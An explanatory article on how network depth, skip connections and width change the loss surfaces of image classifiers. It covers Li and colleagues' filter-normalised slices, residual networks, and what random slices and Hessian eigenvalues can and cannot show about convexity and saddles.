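# How network depth changes the loss surface, from nearly convex to chaotic, and what this means for training

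## Loss surfaces and the difficulty of training deep networks

The loss surface of a neural network is its training loss as a function of all its weights. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss surfaces of image classifiers. As the networks gained layers, the slices went from nearly convex to irregular, which the paper calls "chaotic". Widening the layers or adding skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, prevented this change. The networks with rough surfaces were also harder to train and made more mistakes on new images, which raises the question of how much the shape of the surface contributes to these problems.

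### The loss as a function of the weights

A classifier contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. For a training set of m images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the loss is the average

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network's prediction for image i gets worse. The images and labels stay fixed during training, so L depends on θ alone. With two weights one can draw L as a height above a plane. The smallest residual network discussed below has about 270,000 weights, and its surface lies over a space of that many dimensions.

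Gradient descent starts from random weights θ and moves downhill on the loss surface. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images, often 128.

Lecture slides from National Taiwan University use a network small enough to work through by hand. The network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. For a single training example with input 1 and correct output 1, the squared-error loss is L = (1 − w₁w₂)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the loss is 0.5625 and its slope with respect to each weight is −0.75. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves both weights to 0.575 and lowers the loss to about 0.448. Further steps lead towards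 (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. On a convex surface every local minimum is also a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. The two-weight loss is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them. The second layer makes it non-convex, since a single weight would give L = (1 − w)², which is a parabola.

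The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the surface bends at a point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends up and negative where it bends down. A smooth function is convex exactly when none of these eigenvalues is negative anywhere. At the origin of the example, both slopes are zero and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The loss rises if the weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions and falls if they move by equal amounts in the same direction, so the origin is a saddle point. Gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a saddle permanently, but it slows down nearby because the slopes are tiny. Starting from (0.01, 0.01) with the same learning rate as before, the weights take more than twenty steps to reach 0.5.

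At the minimum (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where every point fits the example perfectly. The point (2, 0.5) is also on that curve, but the larger eigenvalue there is 8.5. The network computes the same function at both points, so curvature depends partly on how the weights are scaled.

### Depth, width and batch normalisation

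The networks are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. A ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. Depth is the number of layers with weights, and width is the number of filters in each layer.

Most of these networks also use batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced because small changes to early weights grow as they pass through a deep network. The method takes the values of one unit over a batch, with mean μ and variance σ², and computes

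x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale γ and the shift β along with the other weights. If γ equals the old standard deviation and β the old mean, the second step undoes the first, so normalising a layer does not shrink the range of functions it can represent. Ioffe and Szegedy could use much higher learning rates with the method, and an image classifier matched the accuracy of its unnormalised version in one fourteenth of the training steps.

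### Why deeper plain networks trained worse

By 2015, normalisation and careful initialisation had made it possible to start training networks with tens of layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) then found a different obstacle, which they called degradation. In some experiments, they trained plain networks, which have no skip connections, on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The networks had 20, 32, 44 or 56 layers of the same simple design, and the deeper ones had higher error on the training images. A plain network with 110 layers stayed above 60% error.

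The same thing happened on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Going from 18 to 34 plain layers raised the validation error from 27.94% to 28.54%, and the 34-layer network had the higher training error throughout training.

This is odd, because a deeper network can always compute the same function as a shallower one. If we copy the layers of a trained 20-layer network into a 56-layer network and set the 36 extra layers to pass their input through unchanged, the two networks give the same outputs and make the same training errors. The extra layers can do this even with ReLUs, because the values that reach them are already non-negative, and even with batch normalisation, because its scale and shift can cancel the normalising. So the 56-layer network has weights that match the 20-layer network's training error, but SGD did not find them.

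For the same reason, overfitting cannot be the explanation. A network overfits when it fits accidents of the training set that do not carry over to new data. Its training error is then low and its test error high, but He and colleagues saw the training error go up.

The argument shows that the deep surface has a point at least as low as the one the shallow network reached, but not why SGD failed to get that low. Poor local minima, long flat stretches, or valleys so narrow that only tiny steps are safe could lie between a random start and that point. He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients (slopes that shrink towards zero in the early layers) were an unlikely cause, since the gradients in their normalised networks had healthy sizes. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks might converge at exponentially low rates, and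 left the reason for later study. Li and colleagues tried to explain it with their slices of the loss surface.

### The residual block

He and colleagues' remedy was to make "pass the input through unchanged" the default. If a few layers ought to compute some function H(x), a residual block lets them compute only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x and then adds the input back:

y = x + F(x).

In the basic residual block, the function F consists of two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them, and another ReLU follows the addition. To copy its input, a plain stack of layers needs a particular setting of its filters, whereas a residual block only needs weights close to zero. The skip connection has no weights, so a plain network and its residual counterpart can have the same depth, width and number of parameters.

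On CIFAR-10 the order reversed. The residual networks had these test errors:

| Layers | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 110 | 1,202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 8.75 | 7.51 | 7.17 | 6.97 | 6.43 | 7.93 |

The 6.43% error at 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. He and colleagues published the results for the matching plain networks only as curves, but these are enough to show that the plain 110-layer network's error was above 60%. On ImageNet, the residual networks had errors of 27.88% with 18 layers and 25.03% with 34. At 18 layers, the skip connections sped up early training but hardly changed the final error.

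A later paper by the same group, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, spells out the difference between the two designs. If nothing but addition happens on the skip path, the signal after L blocks is a sum,

x_L = x₀ + F₀(x₀) + F₁(x₁) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1}),

while in a plain network, leaving aside ReLUs and normalisation, it is a product of weight matrices applied to x₀. The two-weight example gives a feel for this. With a skip connection around each weight, its output becomes (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)x. The surface keeps exactly its old shape but shifts by one unit in each direction, so the saddle moves from the origin to (−1, −1), and small starting weights no longer begin beside it. In this toy case the skip connections smooth nothing and only change where training begins. Real blocks contain ReLUs and more than one layer, and there the shape can change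 as well.

The 2016 experiments give a second reason to think the problem is optimisation. He and colleagues replaced the bare skip connections of a 110-layer network with small convolutional layers. These layers could have learned to copy their input, so the new network could represent everything the original could. Training error nevertheless went up, and test error rose from 6.61% to 12.22%. In another variant, a learned gate controlled how much signal the skip path carried. Test error was 12.86% when the gates started half open and 6.91% when they started almost fully open. The two networks had the same architecture and therefore the same loss surface, but training began at different points on it.

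Skip connections delay degradation as depth increases, but they do not eliminate it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports results for simplified networks with and without skip connections, ten of each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 without skip connections and from 0.055 to 0.083 with them. In *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020), the original residual design had a higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and it did not begin to converge with 2,000 or more layers.

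These results bear on the 1,202-layer network in the table, which got fewer than 0.1% of its training images wrong but did worse on test images than the 110-layer network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters may be too many for such a small dataset. Overfitting is probably not the only cause. In 2016 they moved the normalisation and the ReLU to the front of each block, so that the skip path carried the signal unchanged, and the test error of a 1,001-layer network fell from 7.61% to 4.92%. Its training loss also fell much faster and ended lower than that of any other model they examined. Extreme depth had evidently still been hampering optimisation, even when the network classified nearly every training image correctly. Better regularisation may account for part of the improvement, since in networks of 110 and 164 layers the new block gave lower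 test error despite slightly higher training loss.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Trainability is the ability of a standard optimiser to reach low training loss in a reasonable number of steps. It depends on both the network and the training recipe, as the 110-layer plain network shows. In *All You Need is Beyond a Good Init*, Xie, Xiong and Pu (2017) trained a close copy of it with ordinary SGD and reached 11.83% test accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Li and colleagues started their version at a learning rate of 0.01, instead of the 0.1 that He and colleagues had generally used, and trained for nearly twice as many passes through the data. Their test error was 16.44%, or 83.56% accuracy, which is poor for CIFAR-10 but far better than guessing.

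Training error is the share of training images that the finished network gets wrong, and test error is the same share for images it never saw. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Li and colleagues' results for networks with and without skip connections show why it pays to keep these apart (the last column follows by subtraction):

| Network | Initial learning rate | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Gap (points) |
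|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.29 | 7.37 | 7.08 |
| Plain, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.56 | 8.18 | 7.62 |
| Residual, 56 layers | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.89 | 5.84 |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.1 | 6.49 | 13.31 | 6.82 |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.01 | 0.70 | 10.83 | 10.13 |
| Residual, 110 layers | 0.1 | 0.04 | 5.79 | 5.75 |
| Plain, 110 layers | 0.01 | 8.73 | 16.44 | 7.71 |

Between 20 and 110 plain layers, the test error doubles, but the gap between training and test error barely changes. Almost all of the extra test error is extra training error. The deep network does badly on new images because it did not fit the training images well. The 56-layer plain network with the smaller learning rate fits the training images nearly as well as the 20-layer plain network, but its test error is 2.65 points higher, so it loses accuracy because it fails to generalise. With the larger learning rate, the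 same architecture has a smaller gap but a higher test error, so a small gap alone does not mean that a network performs well. The table gives one result per setting, and small differences may be chance.

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) analyses very wide and very deep networks theoretically and finds large ranges of settings in which a network can memorise its training set but fail completely on new data.

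When Li and colleagues write that the transition to chaotic surfaces "coincides with a dramatic drop in generalization error", they mean that the error rises. In their table, the test error of plain networks increases from 8.18% at 20 layers to 16.44% at 110. They use "generalization error" to mean test error, while Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, defines it as the difference between test and training error. By Qi's definition, the two plain networks are almost level, at 7.62 and 7.71 percentage points.

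## How pictures of a loss surface are made and what they can show

To draw a slice of a loss surface, Li and colleagues started from the trained weights, chose two directions through that point, and plotted the loss on the plane these directions span. The plane is a tiny sample of the surface, and the picture depends on the choice of directions and how far the plot extends along them.

### From trained weights to a contour plot

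Earlier researchers had often plotted the loss along a straight line between two sets of weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this from a random start to the end of training, the loss appeared to have no local minima on the way. Li and colleagues thought that lines hide most non-convexity, so they used planes. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network and call its final weights θ*.
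2. Draw two random directions, δ and η. Each is a list with one number per weight, and each number is an independent sample from a Gaussian (normal) distribution.
3. Rescale each direction one filter at a time, so that its part for a filter is as long as the filter itself.
4. Compute the training loss f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη) for a grid of values of α and β, and draw contour lines through points of equal loss.

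The rescaling is called filter normalisation. Let θ_ij be the weights of filter j in layer i, and d_ij the matching part of a random direction. The method makes the replacement

d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) ‖θ_ij‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. In a fully connected layer, the weights that feed one unit count as a filter. Suppose a filter has only two weights, 3 and 4, and so has length 5. If the random draw for it is (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1, the normalised version is (4, −3). Moving to α = 0.1 changes the filter to (3.4, 3.7), and moving to α = 1 changes it to (7, 1).

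The random draw in this example is exactly perpendicular to the filter. For a filter with hundreds of weights, a random draw is almost always nearly perpendicular, so at α = 1 the filter is about 41% longer and has turned by about 45 degrees. The standard plots run from −1 to 1 on both axes, so at their edges the random part of each filter is as large as the trained part.

The default grid has 51 × 51 points, and each of these 2,601 points requires a pass through the whole training set. For the 56-layer residual network this took about an hour on a workstation with four graphics processors. Li and colleagues used 251 × 251 points for their most detailed picture of the 56-layer plain network, which would take about a day at the same speed. The default points are 0.04 apart, so the default grid can miss a bump much narrower than that.

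According to the instructions for Li and colleagues' code, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the code calculates the loss without the random cropping and mirroring of images used in training. It also sets the random directions to zero for biases and for the scales and shifts of batch normalisation, so a slice omits any curvature along those parameters. For three-dimensional renderings, the instructions recommend a logarithmic height scale with a cap of 10, which flattens the peaks and exaggerates height differences in the low areas.

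### Why the length of the weights matters

The two-weight network from the previous section, with loss (1 − w₁w₂)², shows why step 3 is necessary. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without changing the network's output. But adding 0.1 to each weight raises the loss to 0.044 at the first point and to 1.04 at the second. The largest curvature is 4 at the first point and 200 at the second. A slice with unscaled directions would therefore make the second point look far sharper.

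With filter normalisation, each weight here counts as its own filter, so a step of 0.1 changes it by 10%. The two points move to (1.1, 1.1) and (11, 0.11), and the loss is 0.044 at both.

The same trade between layers works if a ReLU sits between them, because multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. A NIPS (2018) reviewer of the paper objected that this does not hold for other activation functions, and the published version mentions the restriction. Batch normalisation gives a second kind of scale invariance. If every weight in a filter grows tenfold, the mean and standard deviation of its outputs also grow tenfold, and the normalisation cancels the change. The filter's length then has no effect on the network's output, but it does affect a raw slice, because a step of fixed size changes the direction of a short filter much more than that of a long one.

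### The batch-size experiment

To show how badly raw plots can mislead, Li and colleagues examined the common belief that SGD with small batches ends in flat regions and generalises well, while large batches lead to sharp regions and higher test error. They trained a nine-layer VGG-type convolutional network, which has no skip connections, on CIFAR-10. One run used batches of 128 images and the other used batches of 8,192, about a sixth of the training set, with the same number of passes through the data. They then plotted the loss along the line between the two sets of final weights. They made this comparison once for training without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and once for training with it.

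| Weight decay | Batch size | Test error (%) | Appearance in the raw plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 7.37 | Wide |
| None | 8,192 | 11.07 | Sharp |
| 0.0005 | 128 | 6.00 | Sharp |
| 0.0005 | 8,192 | 10.19 | Wide |

The small batch generalised better both times, but weight decay reversed which batch size looked sharper. The length of the weights explains the reversal. One pass through the data takes about 390 updates with batches of 128, but only six or seven with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, so more updates make them larger, whereas weight decay shrinks them more with more updates. In both settings the run with the smaller weights looked sharper. When Li and colleagues plotted the length of the weights against the number of updates instead of the number of passes, it changed at the same pace for both batch sizes.

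They then drew separate slices around each result with filter-normalised directions. In these slices, the large-batch results looked somewhat sharper in both settings, "although not dramatically so", which was consistent with their higher test errors. Rescaling whole layers instead of single filters worked less well, since in one comparison the flatter-looking result had the higher test error.

This is good evidence that raw plots can measure the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that normalised plots measure the right one, because it rests on visual comparisons of a few networks. Another of the NIPS reviewers called it "eyeball based analysis" and asked for numbers. The correction also does not always change the outcome. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses filter normalisation for its own measurements but reports mostly the same conclusions without it.

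### Plotting the path of the optimiser

Random directions cannot show the route that SGD took across the surface, because in high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. For n weights, the typical cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is about √(2/(πn)). The 56-layer residual network has about 856,000 weights, so a movement of length 1 typically appears on a random axis as a movement of about 0.0009. When Li and colleagues projected the path of SGD onto two random directions, almost all of the motion disappeared. Replacing one of the random axes with the direction from the start to the end of training does not help, because the path then looks straight only because the remaining random axis misses its detours.

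Li and colleagues instead chose the axes by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They recorded the weights θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ after each pass through the data, subtracted the final weights θₙ from each, and used the first two principal directions as axes. For the nine-layer network, these captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path. Early in training, the paths crossed the contour lines at right angles, as steepest descent would. Later, in training with small batches and weight decay, they ran almost parallel to the contours and circled the final point until the learning rate dropped, when they turned sharply inwards.

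Random walks also produce low-dimensional paths, which undermines Li and colleagues' inference that the paths they saw were a sign of wide, nearly convex regions drawing the optimiser in. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk whose steps are random and independent. If the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal direction captures a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation. The first direction therefore captures 61% and the second 15%, or 76% together, although no loss surface guides the walk. The figures for the training paths, 40% to 90%, lie on both sides of this value.

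Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined a real training run, a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Its variation was spread across the principal components much like that of a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share. This suggests that the network moved in a consistent direction over long stretches, but a two-dimensional PCA plot would have captured most of its path even without this consistent movement. Their analysis also offers a simple explanation for the circling. In a high-dimensional bowl, a walk with constant noise settles at a fixed distance from the bottom, where the inward pull balances the outward push of the noise. A lower learning rate weakens the noise, so the walk can move closer to the bottom.

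A plane can also pass through chosen points. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes planes through three critical points, where the slope is zero or nearly zero. These planes give a broader view than a patch around one minimiser, but drawing one requires finding three such points first.

### The curvature of a random slice

The same averaging that makes random directions useless for following a path also limits what they reveal about the shape of the surface. Take a single random direction z, before any filter normalisation, and let g(t) = L(θ* + tz) be the loss along it. Its second derivative at the centre is

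g″(0) = zᵀHz,

where H is the Hessian at θ*. Let λ₁, …, λ_N be the eigenvalues of H, and let zᵢ be the component of z along the i-th eigenvector. A Gaussian direction looks the same from every angle, so the zᵢ are again independent standard normal numbers, and

g″(0) = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ².

Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The curvature along a random direction therefore has mean Σᵢ λᵢ, which is the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries), and variance 2Σᵢ λᵢ².

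A saddle with 1,000 eigenvalues of +1 and 800 of −1 has 800 perpendicular directions in which the loss falls. Nearly every random line through it still looks like the bottom of a valley, because the curvature along each line mixes all 1,800 eigenvalues and the positive ones have a small majority. The average curvature along a random direction is 1,000 − 800 = 200, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 1,800) = 60. A random direction curves downwards only if its curvature is more than three standard deviations below the average, which happens about once in 2,300 draws.

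A plane contains many directions, so it has a better chance of including one that leads down. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked out the curvatures of a two-dimensional random slice. With A = ηᵀHη, B = ηᵀHδ and C = δᵀHδ, the highest and lowest curvatures are

κ± = ½(A + C ± √((A − C)² + 4B²)).

The slice shows a saddle when κ₊ is positive and κ₋ negative. If N is large, A, B and C are close to normally distributed, and the probability of seeing a saddle works out at approximately

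(1/√2) exp(−(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / (4Σᵢ λᵢ²)).

Böttcher and Wheeler ran simulations with a loss function whose Hessian has only the eigenvalues +1 and −1, apart from a single zero. They returned to these in Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*. Each of their cases used 10,000 random slices, and the results come close to the formula:

| Eigenvalues of +1 | Eigenvalues of −1 | Trace | Slices showing a saddle, by the formula | In the simulation |
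|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 71% | About 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.3% | About 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | Practically none | Practically none |

All three points are saddles. Random slices usually reveal the first but almost never the other two. The majority needed to hide a saddle also becomes proportionally smaller as the number of weights grows. With a million eigenvalues of ±1, a split of 502,400 to 497,600 would hide a saddle about as well as the split of 1,000 to 800.

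The eigenvalues of a trained network are much less uniform, and a few are very large. In the two image classifiers that Böttcher and Wheeler measured, the largest ones were positive. Their 56-layer residual network had a smallest eigenvalue of −16.4 and a largest of 5,007.9. For DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network whose skip connections append earlier outputs instead of adding them, the values were −109.1 and 1,937.5. Random slices again hid the negative eigenvalues, and both networks appeared to have ended training at a minimum. When Böttcher and Wheeler instead plotted the loss along the eigenvectors of the smallest and largest eigenvalues, both plots showed saddles.

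Finding these eigenvectors did not require computing the full Hessian H, which would have hundreds of billions of entries even for the smaller network. An ordinary gradient calculation gives ∇L. The dot product of ∇L with a fixed vector v is a single number, and the gradient of that number is Hv. An algorithm can use repeated products of this kind to find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, λ₁. Applying the same algorithm to H − λ₁I, where I is the identity matrix, then finds the eigenvalue furthest from λ₁, at the other end of the range.

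In the DenseNet, moving along the hidden downward direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the supposed minimum, though the loss on test images was large at that point. In the residual network, the training loss could be reduced only slightly. The 2024 chapter describes the same comparison for two small networks that learned a curve from 50 points. The lowest training loss in the slice along the eigenvectors was more than 9% below the lowest in the random slice for the two-layer network, and more than 26% below it for the ten-layer network. More training steps might also have produced these improvements.

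Random slices can also hide directions in which the loss rises unusually fast. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares random changes to a language model's weights with the worst change of the same length, found by running SGD to increase the loss. Most random directions are safe over some distance, but the model's abilities collapse after a short distance along the worst one. One very large λᵢ has little effect on the sum above when it is one of billions of terms, but a search can find its direction.

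### What filter normalisation changes in this calculation

Filter normalisation turns the average curvature into a weighted sum. For a filter f with n_f weights, the random draw divided by its length is a unit vector that points in every direction with equal probability. Its n_f squared entries add up to 1, so each is 1/n_f on average, and the product of two different entries averages zero. Multiplying by the length of the filter, ‖θ_f‖, gives squared entries that average ‖θ_f‖²/n_f. The parts of the direction that belong to different filters are independent, so the terms that link two filters also average out. What remains is

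E[δᵀHδ] = Σ_f (‖θ_f‖²/n_f) tr(H_ff),

where H_ff is the block of the Hessian that belongs to filter f and tr is the trace. The factor ‖θ_f‖²/n_f is the mean square of the filter's weights, so filters with large weights count for more.

The weighting in this formula cancels the effect of scale. If the weights in a filter grow tenfold and another layer compensates, the curvatures in the filter's block shrink by a factor of 100 and the block's weighting factor grows by a factor of 100. In the two-weight example, the ordinary trace is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), while the weighted trace is 4 at both points.

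Filter normalisation makes slices of different networks comparable, but it does nothing to expose a saddle. The curvature in a slice is still a weighted sum of positive and negative curvatures, which can cancel. If the upward and downward curvatures belong to filters with weights of different sizes, normalisation can even shift the sum in either direction.

### What a rough or a smooth slice proves

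A slice can prove that the full loss surface is not convex. Every slice through a convex function is also convex, because any line in the slice is a line in the full space. A single bump where the loss rises above the straight line between two other points of the plot is therefore enough. This proves non-convexity only in the plotted region, and does not show whether an optimiser ever goes there.

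A convex-looking slice does not prove that the surface is convex, since the surface can still curve downward in hundreds of other directions, as the saddle with 800 of them shows. Downward curvature is also common in real networks. In its review of earlier work, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) notes that the Hessian frequently has negative eigenvalues.

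Li and colleagues warned readers about this asymmetry, but Böttcher and Wheeler disputed their reasoning. Li and colleagues wrote that the main curvatures of a random slice are "weighted averages of the principle curvatures of the full-dimensional surface", with chi-square random variables (squares of standard normal numbers) as weights. According to Böttcher and Wheeler, the slice's main curvatures are weighted averages of the Hessian's individual entries, not of its eigenvalues.

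Li and colleagues are right about the curvature along one random direction, except that it is a sum and not an average. It equals Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ², a sum of the eigenvalues with chi-square weights, and expanding it in the entries of the Hessian gives the same number. The objection holds for the two main curvatures of a plane, which depend on a square root and on B, a sum of the eigenvalues with weights ηᵢδᵢ that can be negative. The lower of the two, κ₋, can still be written as a sum of eigenvalues with non-negative weights, since it is the curvature along one direction in the plane. But that direction is the one with the lowest curvature, so the weights depend on the Hessian and no longer follow the chi-square distribution.

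The correction hardly affects Li and colleagues' conclusions. Roughness in a slice still implies non-convexity, by the argument about lines. They also concluded that a convex-looking slice means the average eigenvalue is positive, which is likely but not certain. In the simulation with 500 eigenvalues of each sign, about 30% of the slices did not look like saddles, although the average was exactly zero. With filter normalisation, a convex-looking slice suggests instead that the weighted trace is positive, and this trace can differ in sign from the ordinary one. Böttcher and Wheeler go further and advise against using flatness in a random slice to measure how well a network will generalise, because large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel and make the slice look flat.

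### Maps of the eigenvalues and repeated plots

To check their slices, Li and colleagues computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian, λ_min and λ_max, at every point of some of their plots and mapped the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|. They did this for the 56-layer network with and without skip connections and for DenseNet-121. The ratio was small where the slices looked convex, and for the DenseNet it stayed below 1% over a large part of the plot. In the rough regions they found large negative eigenvalues.

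This check is much stronger than looking at more slices, because the eigenvalues cover every direction and not only the two in the plot. At the saddle with 1,000 upward and 800 downward directions, the ratio would be 1, so the map would show the downward curvature that nearly every slice misses. Still, a small ratio does not mean the surface is convex. Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvalues give ratios of 0.3% for the residual network and 5.6% for the DenseNet, and the DenseNet was the one whose training loss could fall to less than a tenth of its value. Their DenseNet figure is higher than the 1% in Li and colleagues' map, but the map describes a large region and not every point in it, and the two networks may have been trained differently.

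The ratio also depends on the scale of the weights, as raw slices do. At (0.5, 0.5), the two-weight loss has eigenvalues of 1.5 and −0.5, a ratio of 33%. At (5, 0.05), where the network computes the same function, they are about 50 and −0.015, a ratio of 0.03%, so rescaling alone has made the negative eigenvalue look negligible. Filter normalisation doesn't correct this, because it determines where the points of the map lie, but the eigenvalues at those points are still those of the ordinary Hessian. Comparing the ratio between two networks is therefore safer if their weights are of similar size.

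Li and colleagues also tested whether their plots depended on which random directions they drew. They plotted the loss of the nine-layer network along ten different filter-normalised directions, and the curves had almost the same shape. Repeated two-dimensional plots of the 56-layer plain network differed visibly in detail, but all of them were rough. Any one of those rough plots is enough to prove that the loss is non-convex. Agreement between smooth plots is weaker evidence. When many eigenvalues contribute to the curvature along a random direction, all random directions have curvatures close to the same average, so the plots will look alike whether or not the point is a minimum. At the saddle with 800 downward directions, more than 99% of random slices would look like a valley.

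## How the pictured surface changes with depth, skip connections and width

The rough plots of the 56-layer plain network come from a larger set by Li and colleagues. They trained networks with 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections, and plotted a filter-normalised slice of the loss surface around each network's final weights. They then varied the width of the 56-layer networks. The plots are their main evidence that depth makes a nearly convex surface chaotic, and they also used them to explain why very deep plain networks fail to train.

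### The networks and their results

Li and colleagues used the residual networks that He and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10, and made the plain networks by removing the skip connections. They trained every network with SGD and Nesterov momentum for 300 passes through the training set, about 117,000 updates, with batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, and Nesterov's version computes the gradient at the point reached after adding that part. They started the learning rate at 0.1, or 0.01 for some of the deep plain networks, and divided it by 10 after 150, 225 and 275 passes.

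| Network | Initial learning rate | Training loss | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.286 | 7.37 |
| Residual, 56 layers | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 5.89 |
| Residual, 110 layers | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 5.79 |
| Plain, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.560 | 8.18 |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.1 | 0.192 | 6.494 | 13.31 |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.704 | 10.83 |
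| Plain, 110 layers | 0.01 | 0.258 | 8.732 | 16.44 |
| Wide residual, 18 layers | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 5.42 |
| Wide residual, 34 layers | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 4.73 |
| Wide residual, 50 layers | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 4.55 |

In networks with skip connections, the training loss fell from 0.017 at 20 layers to 0.002 at 110. In plain networks, which lack these connections, it rose about tenfold over the same range. The plain network's loss was one and a half times that of the network with skip connections at 20 layers, and more than 100 times at 110.

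The published plots of the 56-layer and 110-layer plain networks differ in learning rate as well as depth: the 56-layer run started at 0.1 and the 110-layer run at 0.01. An earlier version of the paper says its 56-layer plot shows a run that started at 0.01, and describes the plot in the same words. If both versions label their plots correctly, the surface looked rough around the results of both 56-layer runs. The 56-layer run that started at 0.01 had nearly the same training loss as the 20-layer plain network (0.024 against 0.025), so the roughness would not simply mean that training had stopped at a high loss.

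### What the contour plots look like

The plot of the 20-layer plain network has a wide region of convex contours in the centre and no dramatic non-convexity further out. Li and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the original VGG networks for ImageNet trained well with 19 layers and no skip connections.

In the plain 56-layer network, the contours are strongly irregular, and the loss becomes extremely large in some directions. In large parts of the plot, the downhill direction does not point towards the minimiser at the centre. The contours near the centre are also elongated, which Li and colleagues read as a sign of ill-conditioning, where the surface is much steeper in some directions than in others.

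The downhill direction can miss the minimum even on a convex surface, so a miss does not prove that the surface is non-convex. For example, the convex bowl f(a, b) = ½(a² + 25b²) has elliptical contours five times as long as they are wide. At the point (5, 1), the downhill direction is (−5, −25), which is 67 degrees away from the direction of the minimum, (−5, −1). On a convex surface this angle is always below 90 degrees, so a small enough step downhill brings the weights closer to the minimum. Where the contours are non-convex, the angle can exceed 90 degrees, and then even a tiny step moves the weights away from the minimum. Arrows drawn on a slice would also show only the part of the gradient that lies in the plotted plane, while a real SGD step would leave that plane at once.

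The same bowl shows why ill-conditioning slows training. A step of gradient descent multiplies b by 1 − 25η and a by 1 − η, so any learning rate η above 0.08 makes b grow without limit. With η = 0.04, b reaches zero in one step, but a needs 113 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting value. This slow progress doesn't involve a local minimum or saddle. Visible elongation is also more informative in a random slice than in a slice along chosen directions. If many eigenvalues contribute, any two random axes have nearly the same curvature, so strongly elongated contours near the centre suggest that a few directions account for much of the curvature.

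The slice of the 110-layer plain network is even more irregular, and the loss rises steeply in every direction shown. Both deep plain networks appear to sit in fairly sharp minima, meaning that the contour lines around the centre are close together.

The residual networks show almost none of this. Li and colleagues report that the contour at a loss of 0.1 has nearly the same width and shape at 20 and 110 layers. The deep plain networks have no such contour, because their training losses at the centre (0.192 and 0.258 in the table) are already above 0.1. At 20 layers, the skip connections made hardly any visible difference.

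DenseNet-121, which had a test error of 4.37%, also had a smooth slice with "no noticeable non-convexity". Li and colleagues took this smoothness as a sign that other kinds of skip connection have the same effect, though they did not plot a DenseNet without its skip connections. The comparison between plain and residual networks is cleaner because those pairs differ only in the connections and, at 110 layers, in the learning rate.

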